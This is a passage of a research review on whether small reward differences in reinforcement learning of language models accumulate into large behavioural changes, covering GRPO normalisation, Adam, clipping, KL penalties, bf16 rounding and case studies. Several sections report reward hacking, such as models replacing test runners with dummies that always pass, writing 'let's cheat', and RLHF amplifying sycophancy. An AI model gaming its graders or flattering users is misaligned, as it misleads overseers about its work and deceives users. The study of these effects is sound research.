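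*Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that already had more than one style of reasoning, using a mixture of "evaluation" and "inversion" problems in finite arithmetic. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy whether evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the mixture, and the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of evaluation problems. The models had learned which problems each style suited, but a tester who saw only the totals in the 90% run might have concluded that one style was taking over.

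The idea of a critical number of tasks has a partial analogy in supervised learning. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies small networks trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. A network can memorize the individual processes or learn a general method for predicting new ones. With more than about 256 processes, it could memorize only some of them. An extrapolation suggests that with more than about 5,000, it would memorize none.

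Longer training may work against a single general motivation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that networks trained on enough tasks to favour the general solution moved closer to it over 100,000 steps, but also moved closer to the memorizing solution. The paper suggests that with long enough training, networks would probably begin to move away from the general solution at every level of task diversity it examined. If reinforcement learning behaves similarly, training on many tasks could favour a general motivation early on, but a very long run could still produce separate motivations for particular tasks.

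Very broad training may also make a model slower to learn from new tasks, which would weaken Mallen and Shlegeris's reply. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), a little diversity helped agents learn a sequence of new task distributions, but a lot of diversity hindered them.

### What experiments on trained models show

*Physics of RL* proposes a direct test. Experimenters would build environments in which reward-seeking reasoning helps, fine-tune a language model to do some of this reasoning, and train the model on each environment alone to measure skills and transfer. They would then train it on increasingly large sets of environments to see whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting level when there are more environments. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation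 effects on rl dynamics* lists the extension to multiple tasks as an open problem.

Some experiments bear on individual parts of the model. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) tested the case in which training changes how often a language model uses each of its behaviours but not the behaviours themselves. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The two sets of questions differed only in their labels. After reinforcement learning on A alone, Gemma almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B.

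The update from one kind of task transferred almost completely to the other, as the argument from breadth requires. But the pressure was strong, because one character answered and the other refused. The fine-tuning had also linked the two tasks through a shared name.

In a further experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled tasks with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks, but it still performed poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. New tasks can therefore replace one narrow pattern with another if training has no general pattern to strengthen. The experimenters deliberately built the model this way, so the result shows only that this can happen.

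A skill can transfer to new tasks without the inclination to use it, as the toy model allows. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 ways of exploiting flawed code graders and tested them on 13 others. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. This was supervised fine-tuning, but EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's weaker inclination to use exploits helps explain why smaller Qwen 3 models learned to cheat so slowly in its reinforcement learning runs. The same set of tasks might therefore be broad enough to produce a general habit in one model family but not in another.

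The experiment closest to the full question is in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding environments whose graders could be cheated. They designed one environment so that no single trick would always work, but both models found one that did, by replacing the programs that ran the tests with dummies that always reported success. This trick didn't become dominant, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run.

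The trained models also cheated more often in unfamiliar environments, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But they usually tried the first exploit that came to mind and then stopped. In a maze task, the models could have found the file containing the reward function, but they rarely looked for it. When they did, they exploited it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training had produced a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. They reason that a general drive for reward should have raised scores more evenly wherever a grader could be cheated.

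This counts against the view that a varied set of tasks quickly produces a single motivation, but it doesn't refute the toy model. Nearly all the environments involved software engineering, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that the tasks may have been too similar or the training too short. They also used a slight length penalty, which may have discouraged searching. One of their hypotheses, which conflicts with the toy model, is that a model might learn to see itself as a cheat from a few tricks that always work, but learn only the tricks themselves if there are many different ones. They call the evidence for this somewhat post hoc, and their study didn't vary the number of environments while keeping everything else the same.

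Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model can do on some kinds of input and not others. A model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat, yet reason about its grader in agentic tasks that resemble its training. In the toy model, such a system would have a high propensity to seek reward on some tasks and a low one on others, with little transfer between them. Someone who tested it only on code could wrongly conclude that it seeks reward in general.

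## Do training methods magnify small differences or cap them?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that an update moves a habit in proportion to its reward gap. Real training programs rescale rewards and gradients, cut off some changes and round others to zero. Depending on these details, a reward difference of 0.001 can move a habit as much as a difference of 1, or have no lasting effect however long training continues.

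### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The last step in GRPO's advantage formula is a division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has five correct answers, each earning 1, and one of them also earns a bonus of 0.001 for tidy formatting. The mean is 1.0002 and the standard deviation is about 0.000447, which gives these advantages:

- the answer with the bonus: 0.0008 ÷ 0.000447 ≈ +1.79
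- each of the other four: −0.0002 ÷ 0.000447 ≈ −0.45

One right answer among four wrong ones produces exactly the same advantages, because the size of the difference cancels out. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size, as Yang and colleagues do in their derivations. The other common version gives +2 and −0.5.)

A small constant in the denominator, included to prevent division by zero, reduces this effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) includes the constant when it states the GRPO formula. If the constant is 0.0001, the bonus of 0.001 still produces an advantage of +1.46, but a bonus of 0.0001 produces +0.55 and a bonus of 0.00001 only +0.08. If the constant is 0.000001, even a bonus of 0.00001 produces +1.46.

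A small difference is magnified only when it is the largest one in the group. In a group of 16 with one failure, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so a bonus of 0.001 changes an answer's advantage by only about 0.004. Random variation in a grader's scores would outweigh the bonus in the same way.

A tiny bonus therefore matters more as the model improves and more groups contain only correct answers. Those groups would contribute nothing to training without the bonus, but if only some of a group's answers earn it, the group pushes the model at full strength towards whatever earned it. Halving the bonus barely changes that push.

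Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the grader-checking habit's gap much less, because the hidden tests only pass or fail a program. In a group of 16 with mixed results, the standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division can multiply the gap by no more than about 3.9, however rare failures become. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to make recommendations, works out the same contrast for groups of eight. With rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. With a reward averaged over 40 people's choices, it can magnify one person's vote 40-fold. A Llama model trained on the averaged reward diverged after about 850 steps, but kept improving when the reward was scaled by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A Qwen model with an added control on output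 length trained normally despite the per-group division, so the worst case isn't typical.

Several other research groups have reported this problem. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes it in image generation, where a reward model often gives nearly identical scores to all the images in a group. The division turns the small differences between scores into an "illusory advantage", and the image generator learns to exploit quirks of the scoring. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds it in language-model agents that rarely succeed. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in a small extra reward for good predictions, and training on that difference made the agents collapse.

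A filter that discards groups with identical results should remove these cases, but *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) notes that it can miss some if it compares total scores that include small bonuses. The bonuses can make scores differ within a group in which every answer failed, so the group can stay in the batch. According to the same paper, evidence on agents shows that either dropping the all-fail groups or removing the division can prevent the collapse.

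Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They proposed a variant without the division, called Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, a group's update is proportional to this standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. A question with one failure in 16 attempts therefore carries about half the weight of an evenly split question under GRPO and about a quarter under Dr. GRPO, so pressure that depends on rare failures fades faster under Dr. GRPO.

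The division can also change where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, under which two answers survive indefinitely. For groups of four, the theory predicts that the leading answer's share settles at 87.5% without the division and 68.6% with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 69.5%.

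In ordinary short runs, the training method's effect on accuracy is hard to see. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of GRPO on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, their average accuracies lay between 49.7% and 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. These results are little evidence of how the variants affect a weakly rewarded habit, because such a habit could grow a lot without changing accuracy.

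### How Adam changes the size of a step

After the training program has computed a gradient, an optimizer decides how far to move each weight. The usual choice is Adam, or its close relative AdamW. Leaving out a small constant, its rule is:

change in a weight = learning rate × recent average gradient ÷ recent typical size of the gradient

Suppose a weight's gradient averages 0.01, with random variation of about 1 around that average. Adam's average step is then about 1% of the learning rate. If the average gradient and the variation both become 100 times smaller, the average step stays the same. If only the average gradient shrinks, which McCandlish and colleagues found to be common, the average step shrinks in proportion.

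A model that is mastering its tasks falls between these two cases. Suppose only one group in 100 still has mixed results, and the habit is as useful in those groups as before. The average gradient is then 100 times smaller, but the noise is only 10 times smaller because its variance is proportional to the number of groups that contribute. Adam's drift depends on the ratio of the two, so it falls by a factor of 10. The pressure therefore shrinks only with the square root of the share of groups that have mixed results.

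Adam can reverse the earlier result in which a gap of 0.01 / (1 + t/200)² raised a habit from 0.1% of rollouts to only 0.7%. If Adam turns this into an effective gap of 0.01 / (1 + t/200), the habit reaches 72% after 10,000 updates, as in the slow-fading case. For the exponentially fading gap, the running total doubles from 2 to 4 and the habit stops at about 5%. Both results assume that the noise comes from the same tasks the model is mastering. If the batch also contains unsolved tasks on which the habit has no effect, those tasks keep the noise high, and Adam does little to prolong the pressure.

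Adam also limits how much Dr. GRPO helps. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the group's standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.001 adds a negligible amount to the gradient compared with a group that has real failures. But if every answer in every group is correct, the bonus is the only source of gradient, and Adam scales it back up. Only other terms in the training objective, or the small constant in Adam's denominator, would then limit its effect.

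### Biases that need no reward gap

Some parts of the method favour certain habits even when those habits earn no extra reward. Liu and colleagues found that standard GRPO does this with length, because it divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6, each token receives −0.0006 when the answer has 1,000 tokens but only −0.00015 when it has 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, although both earn zero reward. Among correct answers, it favours short ones.

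Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes the length division too. At first, answers grew longer as reward rose under both methods. With GRPO they kept growing even once reward was improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter. The growing length of DeepSeek's answers may therefore be partly a product of the formula, though many people took it as a sign of deeper reasoning. The comparison changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the length division. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in all five open-source implementations they examined of an older method, PPO.

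The bias could help a useless habit persist. If the coding model is usually already stuck when it generates the question "What will the grader check?", the question will appear mostly in long failed attempts. Training would then suppress it more weakly than habits that appear in short failed attempts.

Training programs often use one batch of rollouts for several updates, and clipping limits how far that batch can move a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, reward stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token at 50% can reach 60%, but a token at 0.1% can reach only 0.12%. A token at 90% can never hit the upper limit, because a rise of a fifth would take it past 100%.

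Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *Spurious Rewards* that this favours habits that are already common. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, so no habit could earn more than any other on average. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. During the random-reward training, the share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing Python code, without running it, rose from 65% to more than 90%. This is an increase of at least 1.6 in log-odds, which a constant gap of 0.01 would take about 160 updates to produce under the replicator law with h = 1.

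Before training, answers with code were right 61% of the time and answers without it 35%, so accuracy rose as code use spread, even though the rewards were random. The same random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, they saw no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though individual runs varied widely and some improved by chance.

The later paper *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes the explanation. It presents evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500, and finds that random rewards gave no meaningful gain on newly generated arithmetic problems. It agrees that clipping favours high-probability tokens, but argues that this brought out memorized answers rather than a better way of reasoning.

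Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment with the same settings and reached a different conclusion about clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it sometimes got worse. A distilled Llama model also improved, but a smaller Qwen-Math model that may have memorized the same benchmark did not, which suggests that memorization is not the full explanation. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already right most of the time.

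The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because with random rewards the unclipped signal points in a different direction each time and averages out, while a constant bias accumulates. By the earlier rule for drift and noise, a constant bias 17 times smaller than the noise overtakes it after about 17², or 290, independent rollouts. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence, because they show that a model can gain from random rewards with no clipping bias.

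The two groups agree on a point more relevant to weak selection, which is that clipping tends to concentrate a model on what it already does. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards the model's outputs became less varied with clipping and more varied without it. This concentration works against a rare habit with a slight reward advantage. Shao and colleagues' result also means that a habit becoming more common isn't enough to show that reward selected it. An experimenter would need a comparison run in which the habit earns no reward.

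### What a KL penalty can hold down

A KL penalty charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If b is the strength of the penalty, training maximizes:

average reward − b × KL divergence from the reference model

At the optimum, each rollout's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/b), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If every rollout with a habit earns one fixed reward and every rollout without it earns another, this gives an exact rule:

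odds of the habit at the optimum = odds in the reference model × e^(gap/b)

For a gap of 0.01:

| Penalty strength b | Final propensity, starting from 0.1% | Final propensity, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 5.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.27% | 12.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 28% |
| 0.002 | 13% | 89% |
| 0.001 | 96% | 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the number of updates. With b = 0.01, the habit that starts at 0.1% settles at about 0.27% and stays there however long training continues, apart from the random movement described earlier. With b = 0.001, it settles at about 96%. The habit reaches half of all rollouts only if the penalty b is below about 0.00145.

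The rule gives a different result when rewards vary within each class, as in the coding example, where each program either passes or fails. With b = 0.01, the optimal model almost never fails, with or without the habit, because the penalty for learning to pass is small compared with the reward. The habit's odds rise only by a factor of 0.81 ÷ 0.80, the ratio of the two starting pass rates, so its frequency goes from 0.1% to 0.101%. If the model can learn to pass in ways other than adopting the habit, the table overstates how much a slightly higher pass rate will increase the habit's frequency.

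Rescaling the reward changes the cap. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows that multiplying the reward by some factor weakens the penalty by the same factor, and that no change to the learning rate can undo this. In the paper's simulations, an inflated reward signal made the intended objective rise until about step 70 and then fall, while the objective that training was maximizing kept rising.

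GRPO's division rescales rewards in this way. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.4 multiplies every difference by 2.5, so a gap of 0.01 acts like 0.025. In the fixed-reward case with b = 0.01, this raises the cap on a habit that starts at 0.1% from 0.27% to about 1.2%. The effect is more extreme for the habit that earns the bonus of 0.001, which the same penalty would hold at 0.11% without the division. In groups of otherwise perfect answers, the division makes the bonus act like a gap of about 2, and the penalty then does practically nothing to limit the habit.

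Many current recipes have no such cap. Liu and colleagues, the DAPO recipe, Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs and the experiments in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) all left out the penalty. Other recipes keep a weak one. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, with the original model as the reference. These examples show that dropping the penalty is common, but they are too few to estimate how often developers do it, and companies seldom publish such settings for their largest models.

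Liu and colleagues explain why developers feel able to drop the penalty. It originally kept a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model was accurate. A fixed rule that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the model changes, and doing without a reference model saves memory and computation. But fixed rules can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, on 28.5% of sampled software tasks, an attacker found a program change that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective limits how far a model can move towards exploiting such errors.

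Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. The penalty then limits how fast a habit builds up but no longer sets an endpoint, because each replacement makes the habit's current level the new starting point. DeepSeek used a penalty strength of 0.001 and replaced the reference every 400 updates. With b = 0.01 and h = 1, a habit that starts at 0.1% reaches 0.27% by the first replacement, then grows by nearly the same factor in each later period. After seven periods, or 2,800 updates, it appears in about half of rollouts.

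An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, works like a KL penalty whose reference model chooses evenly among all possibilities. In a simple choice between having a habit and not having it, a model trained with a bonus of strength 0.01 and a reward gap of 0.01 in the habit's favour would settle at showing the habit 73% of the time, or odds of e to 1. The bonus stops a favoured habit from taking over completely, but it also makes a rare habit more common. In a language model, the bonus acts on the choice of tokens, so its effect on a habit also depends on how many ways the model can express that habit.

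### Updates too small to store

Language models commonly run in bf16, a 16-bit number format. The values it can store near a weight w are about w/128 apart, so rounding to the nearest one erases any change smaller than about w/256. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical Adam step at a learning rate of 0.000001 is about 80 times smaller, so it leaves the weight unchanged.

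If the training program keeps only the 16-bit weights, rounding erases each such step before the next one, so even a million steps in the same direction leave the weight unchanged. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, cites work on small language models in which 77–98% of the weights stored this way never changed during fine-tuning. Rounding can therefore keep small changes from building up, but it can erase strongly rewarded changes as well as weakly rewarded ones, because Adam's steps are about the same size whether the reward differences behind them are large or small.

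Most reinforcement learning programs avoid the barrier by keeping a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master copy. Small steps accumulate there until they are large enough to change the 16-bit copy that generates the rollouts. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to 7 billion parameters, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights did not change from one step to the next. A higher learning rate would change more of the 16-bit weights at each step, but training became unstable above about 0.000005.

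Rounding to 16 bits therefore delays the effect of small updates. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4–0.5% of the 16-bit weights in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed per step, and that the 16-bit copy that generates the rollouts lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy. In one logic-puzzle test, one step raised the accuracy of a model running in 32 bits from 17% to 84%, while the 16-bit version stayed at 19% for three steps. A lag of 150 steps makes little difference to a habit that builds up steadily over 10,000 updates. But if the developer gradually lowers the learning rate towards zero, the 16-bit copy can stop changing while the master copy continues to change.

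Random rounding removes most of the lag. If a weight lies a tenth of the way from one 16-bit value to the next, the program rounds it up one time in ten, so small changes survive on average. Gao and Gao combined this with computing the gradient on the same 16-bit copy that generates the rollouts. Their method did better than ordinary rounding in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs, about equally well in six and worse in one. *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) likewise finds that random rounding lets models learn as fast in bf16 as in a more precise 16-bit format.

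Ordinary rounding also makes it harder to test a trained model for weak habits. Gao and Gao found that the saved master copy could score 12 to 50 points lower than the 16-bit copy made from it, although the two differ only by rounding. A test of one copy may therefore give the wrong propensity for the other, and the 16-bit copy is the one whose outputs were rewarded.

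## Have small reward differences grown into large changes in real training?

Testing the build-up argument on a real model requires measuring both how much extra reward a habit earned during training and how much more common it became. Few published studies have both measurements. When a model picks up an odd habit, its developer can count how often it appears but may not know how much extra reward it earned. Researchers who study flawed graders often measure the flaw but don't train a model on it for long, so they don't see how much more common the habit becomes.

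### A slight lean towards thinking

The best-documented case comes from Zhu and colleagues, who studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In thinking mode, these models write out long reasoning before they answer. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty reasoning block, so the model answers directly. Zhu's team trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics, in non-thinking mode only, with a reward based on the final answer regardless of how the model reasoned.

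They used the original model to score how much each answer resembled thinking mode. An answer scored higher if the original model gave its words more probability after a thinking-mode prompt than after a non-thinking one. Before training, they sampled 20 answers to each of 256 questions from the largest model (8 billion parameters) and split them into groups of five, as in training. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the right ones ranked 3.0 percentile points higher on this score on average.

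That figure compares the style of right and wrong answers, so to get a reward gap we have to convert it into how often answers of each style were right. About half of the answers in these groups were right (1,479 of 2,990). If the chance of being right rises steadily with rank, a lead of 3 points means that the more thinking-like half of the answers were right about 52% of the time and the other half about 48%. The reward gap is then roughly 0.045, which is small but more than four times the gap in the coding example.

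The change after 67 training steps was large. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The judge rated its new answers more thinking-like than those from before training 94% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if nothing had changed. For the two smaller models, the rates were 86% and 84%.

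Zhu and colleagues also looked for the change in the models' internal activity. They recorded this activity while each model read the same text in both modes, and used the difference to define a scale from 0 (non-thinking) to 1 (thinking). Training moved the largest model 0.56 of the way along this scale and the smaller ones 0.40 and 0.21.

To find out whether the reward caused this movement, they took a fresh copy of the largest model and made a single update from the 2,990 answers, which moved the model by +0.0075. Rewarding only the right answers moved it by +0.0072, and penalizing only the wrong ones moved it by +0.0057. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, so that right answers no longer did better than wrong ones, the update moved the model by −0.0022. Reinforcing every answer equally moved it by only +0.0006. The direction of the movement therefore depended on which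 answers earned the reward.

It is a coincidence that 0.56 divided by 0.0075 is about 75, close to the 67 training steps. Each step contained four updates, so the run had 268, which at 0.0075 each would have moved the model by 2.0. The test update was also the first step of a new Adam optimizer, which moves every trained weight by the full learning rate however weak the gradient is. The update therefore shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength. Even the shuffled update, which carried no real signal, moved the model by nearly a third as much.

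The path of the run is better evidence that small movements added up. The largest model had moved 0.13 after 15 steps and about 0.55 after 67, or 0.009 per step over the first 15 steps and 0.008 over the next 52. A nearly constant pressure would produce this pattern. But the run was short, and the model still failed more than half of the competition problems at the end, so the pressure probably had little time to fade.

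Thinking also helped far more than the initial gap suggests. In thinking mode, the original model solved 74% of the competition problems. The traces of thinking in its non-thinking answers helped a little, and more thinking helped much more. Zhu's team confirmed that the habit caused part of the improvement. They took the small part of the trained model's internal activity that best separates the two modes and replaced it with the original model's values, which removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. Replacing an equally large part chosen only because it varied a lot removed 22%, and replacing a random part removed none. The benefit of this habit therefore grew as the model thought more, whereas the grader-checking habit adds at most one point in a hundred.

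The model also already had a switch between the modes. A few of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, respond to the empty thinking block and keep the model in non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues copied the output of one of these heads from the trained model into the original, which reproduced 44% of the internal shift. Training could therefore change behaviour a lot by weakening this switch, without building a new way of reasoning.

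Another test shows that rewarding one habit can also move a model towards an unrewarded one that hasn't yet appeared in its answers. In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes a marker to close its block of reasoning. The marker isn't needed in non-thinking mode, and the original model never wrote it there in 1,260 answers. The trained model didn't either. But when the experimenters tripled the change that training had made to the weights, the marker appeared in 51% of answers, usually where it would appear in thinking mode.

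### The spread of the goblins

A commercial example is harder to interpret. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this usage to "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

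The company then compared reinforcement learning outputs with and without the creature words for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The tendency was absent or reversed in the rest, so the habit grew even though the reward didn't consistently favour it.

The audit reports the direction of the reward gap but not its size, and OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high". The goblin case is therefore good evidence that a steady, unintended preference can make a habit spread, but weaker evidence about very small preferences.

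The transfer to other prompts is more informative. Training applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, yet mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. One would expect this if training raised the habit's log-odds equally in both settings, since a rise of 1 makes a rare habit about 2.7 times as common, whether it started in 1% of responses or 0.01%. A habit can therefore transfer almost completely and still look confined to one setting if it started out much rarer in the other.

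Figures from ChatGPT in use are less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | fell |

Mentions became about 40 times as common under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6 times as common under the default one. These figures don't contradict the training measurements, because they reflect every change the company made between the two models, and people may ask different things of different personalities. But they show that nearly complete transfer during training need not lead to equal growth in the finished product.

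The growth that OpenAI measured during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt, can be attributed to reinforcement learning. The habit may also have persisted from one model to the next because OpenAI reused some outputs as supervised fine-tuning examples for later models. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

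Imitation alone tends to reproduce a habit at about the same rate as it appears in the examples. But the next model then starts with a higher propensity for the habit, and under the plain-gradient law, a habit that starts ten times as common takes only about a tenth as long to become dominant. If the developer also chooses high-scoring outputs as examples, this adds another round of selection without a reinforcement learning update.

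GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI doesn't report removing the reward while keeping the examples, or the reverse, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from each. OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the words out of its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 had already dropped when OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, simply because users could no longer select the personality that produced most of them.

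### Do reward models keep favouring the same habits?

A learned reward model could provide the consistent preference that weak selection pressure needs to build up. It is a neural network trained on people's comparisons between answers, and any mistakes it learns will affect every batch it scores.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five such models, including some of the best available, and found several lasting biases. One was against admitting doubt: when they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. Other biases involved the order of the options, agreement with the user and similarity to the writing style of particular language models.

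Fein and colleagues easily weakened the biases about length, hesitation and the order of options by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. The preferences for agreement and for particular writing styles were harder to reduce this way, so they may be more likely to remain after a developer tries to remove biases from the reward.

The results on length show that a bias can also change direction. An older reward model scored padded correct answers above short ones. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen the training data to remove that bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Training against the older model would therefore favor longer answers, while switching to a newer one would reverse that pressure. Over a series of runs, the net change in length could be close to zero even though every reward model had a strong length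 bias.

Other preferences come from the language model a reward model is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models based on Meta's Llama with ones based on Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models favoured words about agency, such as "freedom", while the Gemma-based models favoured words about connection, such as "love". The paper also describes training one model of each kind on the same comparisons with the same settings. The difference between them shrank for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking.

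The difference between the Llama and Gemma versions shrank with more data and had mostly disappeared by around 100,000 comparisons. A version based on Qwen still differed from both with that much data. A pair of models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too. A company that builds each new reward model on the same base could therefore apply the same slight preference in successive runs.

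*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests whether a preference measured in a reward model predicts what happens when a developer selects for high scores. The experimenters used questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the questions, the reward model gave agreement a higher average score. They then sampled several new responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more responses made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to agree on the others.

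After reinforcement learning, a version of the model also agreed with users' mistakes more often than before, although correcting them earned a higher reward on most questions. Counting the questions on which each response earned more is evidently not enough to predict the effect of training. The reward differences may have been larger on the questions where agreeing earned more, or the model may have learned to agree on those questions and carried the habit over to the rest.

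The mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* implies that a small gap in average reward may not predict the result of stronger training. With a strong KL penalty, the average gap determines whether a habit grows. As the penalty weakens, the few highest-scoring responses matter more, and they can reverse the result. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user and always earn 0.6. The other half correct the user, and 90% of these earn 0.5 while 10% earn 1.0. Agreement earns more on average, 0.6 compared with 0.55. With a penalty of strength 1, agreement settles at 51% of responses, up from 50%. With a penalty of 0.1, it falls to 15%. Someone who measured only the average gap, or watched a lightly trained model, would have wrongly expected agreement to increase.

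### Rewarded habits that hardly grew

EleutherAI wanted to observe models learning to cheat but had trouble getting them to do it. Its researchers built about 750 coding problems with flawed graders, covering 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular phrase as a comment. Others required the program to alter the inputs the grader used to compute the expected answer. Every problem description contained hints from which a model could, at least in principle, work out the flaw.

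The researchers trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They tried many variations, giving models one attempt or several with feedback and changing the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to cheat very slowly, or not at all, unless the prompt included an explicit instruction to look for exploits. In one example run, the measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward. That measure overstates the cheating, because many apparent exploits were honest programs with bugs that the flawed grader had missed.

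A slow rise is consistent with the build-up argument, because under the plain-gradient law the frequency of a rare habit barely changes for most of the time before it takes over. EleutherAI doesn't say how many updates these runs contained, so we can't tell whether cheating was still building up or had settled at a low level. The results do show that the opportunity to earn reward by cheating was not enough to make cheating common in any of these runs.

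The variety of exploits probably slowed the change further, because a trick that fools one grader may earn no reward from another, and Qwen3's general tendency to use exploits transferred poorly.

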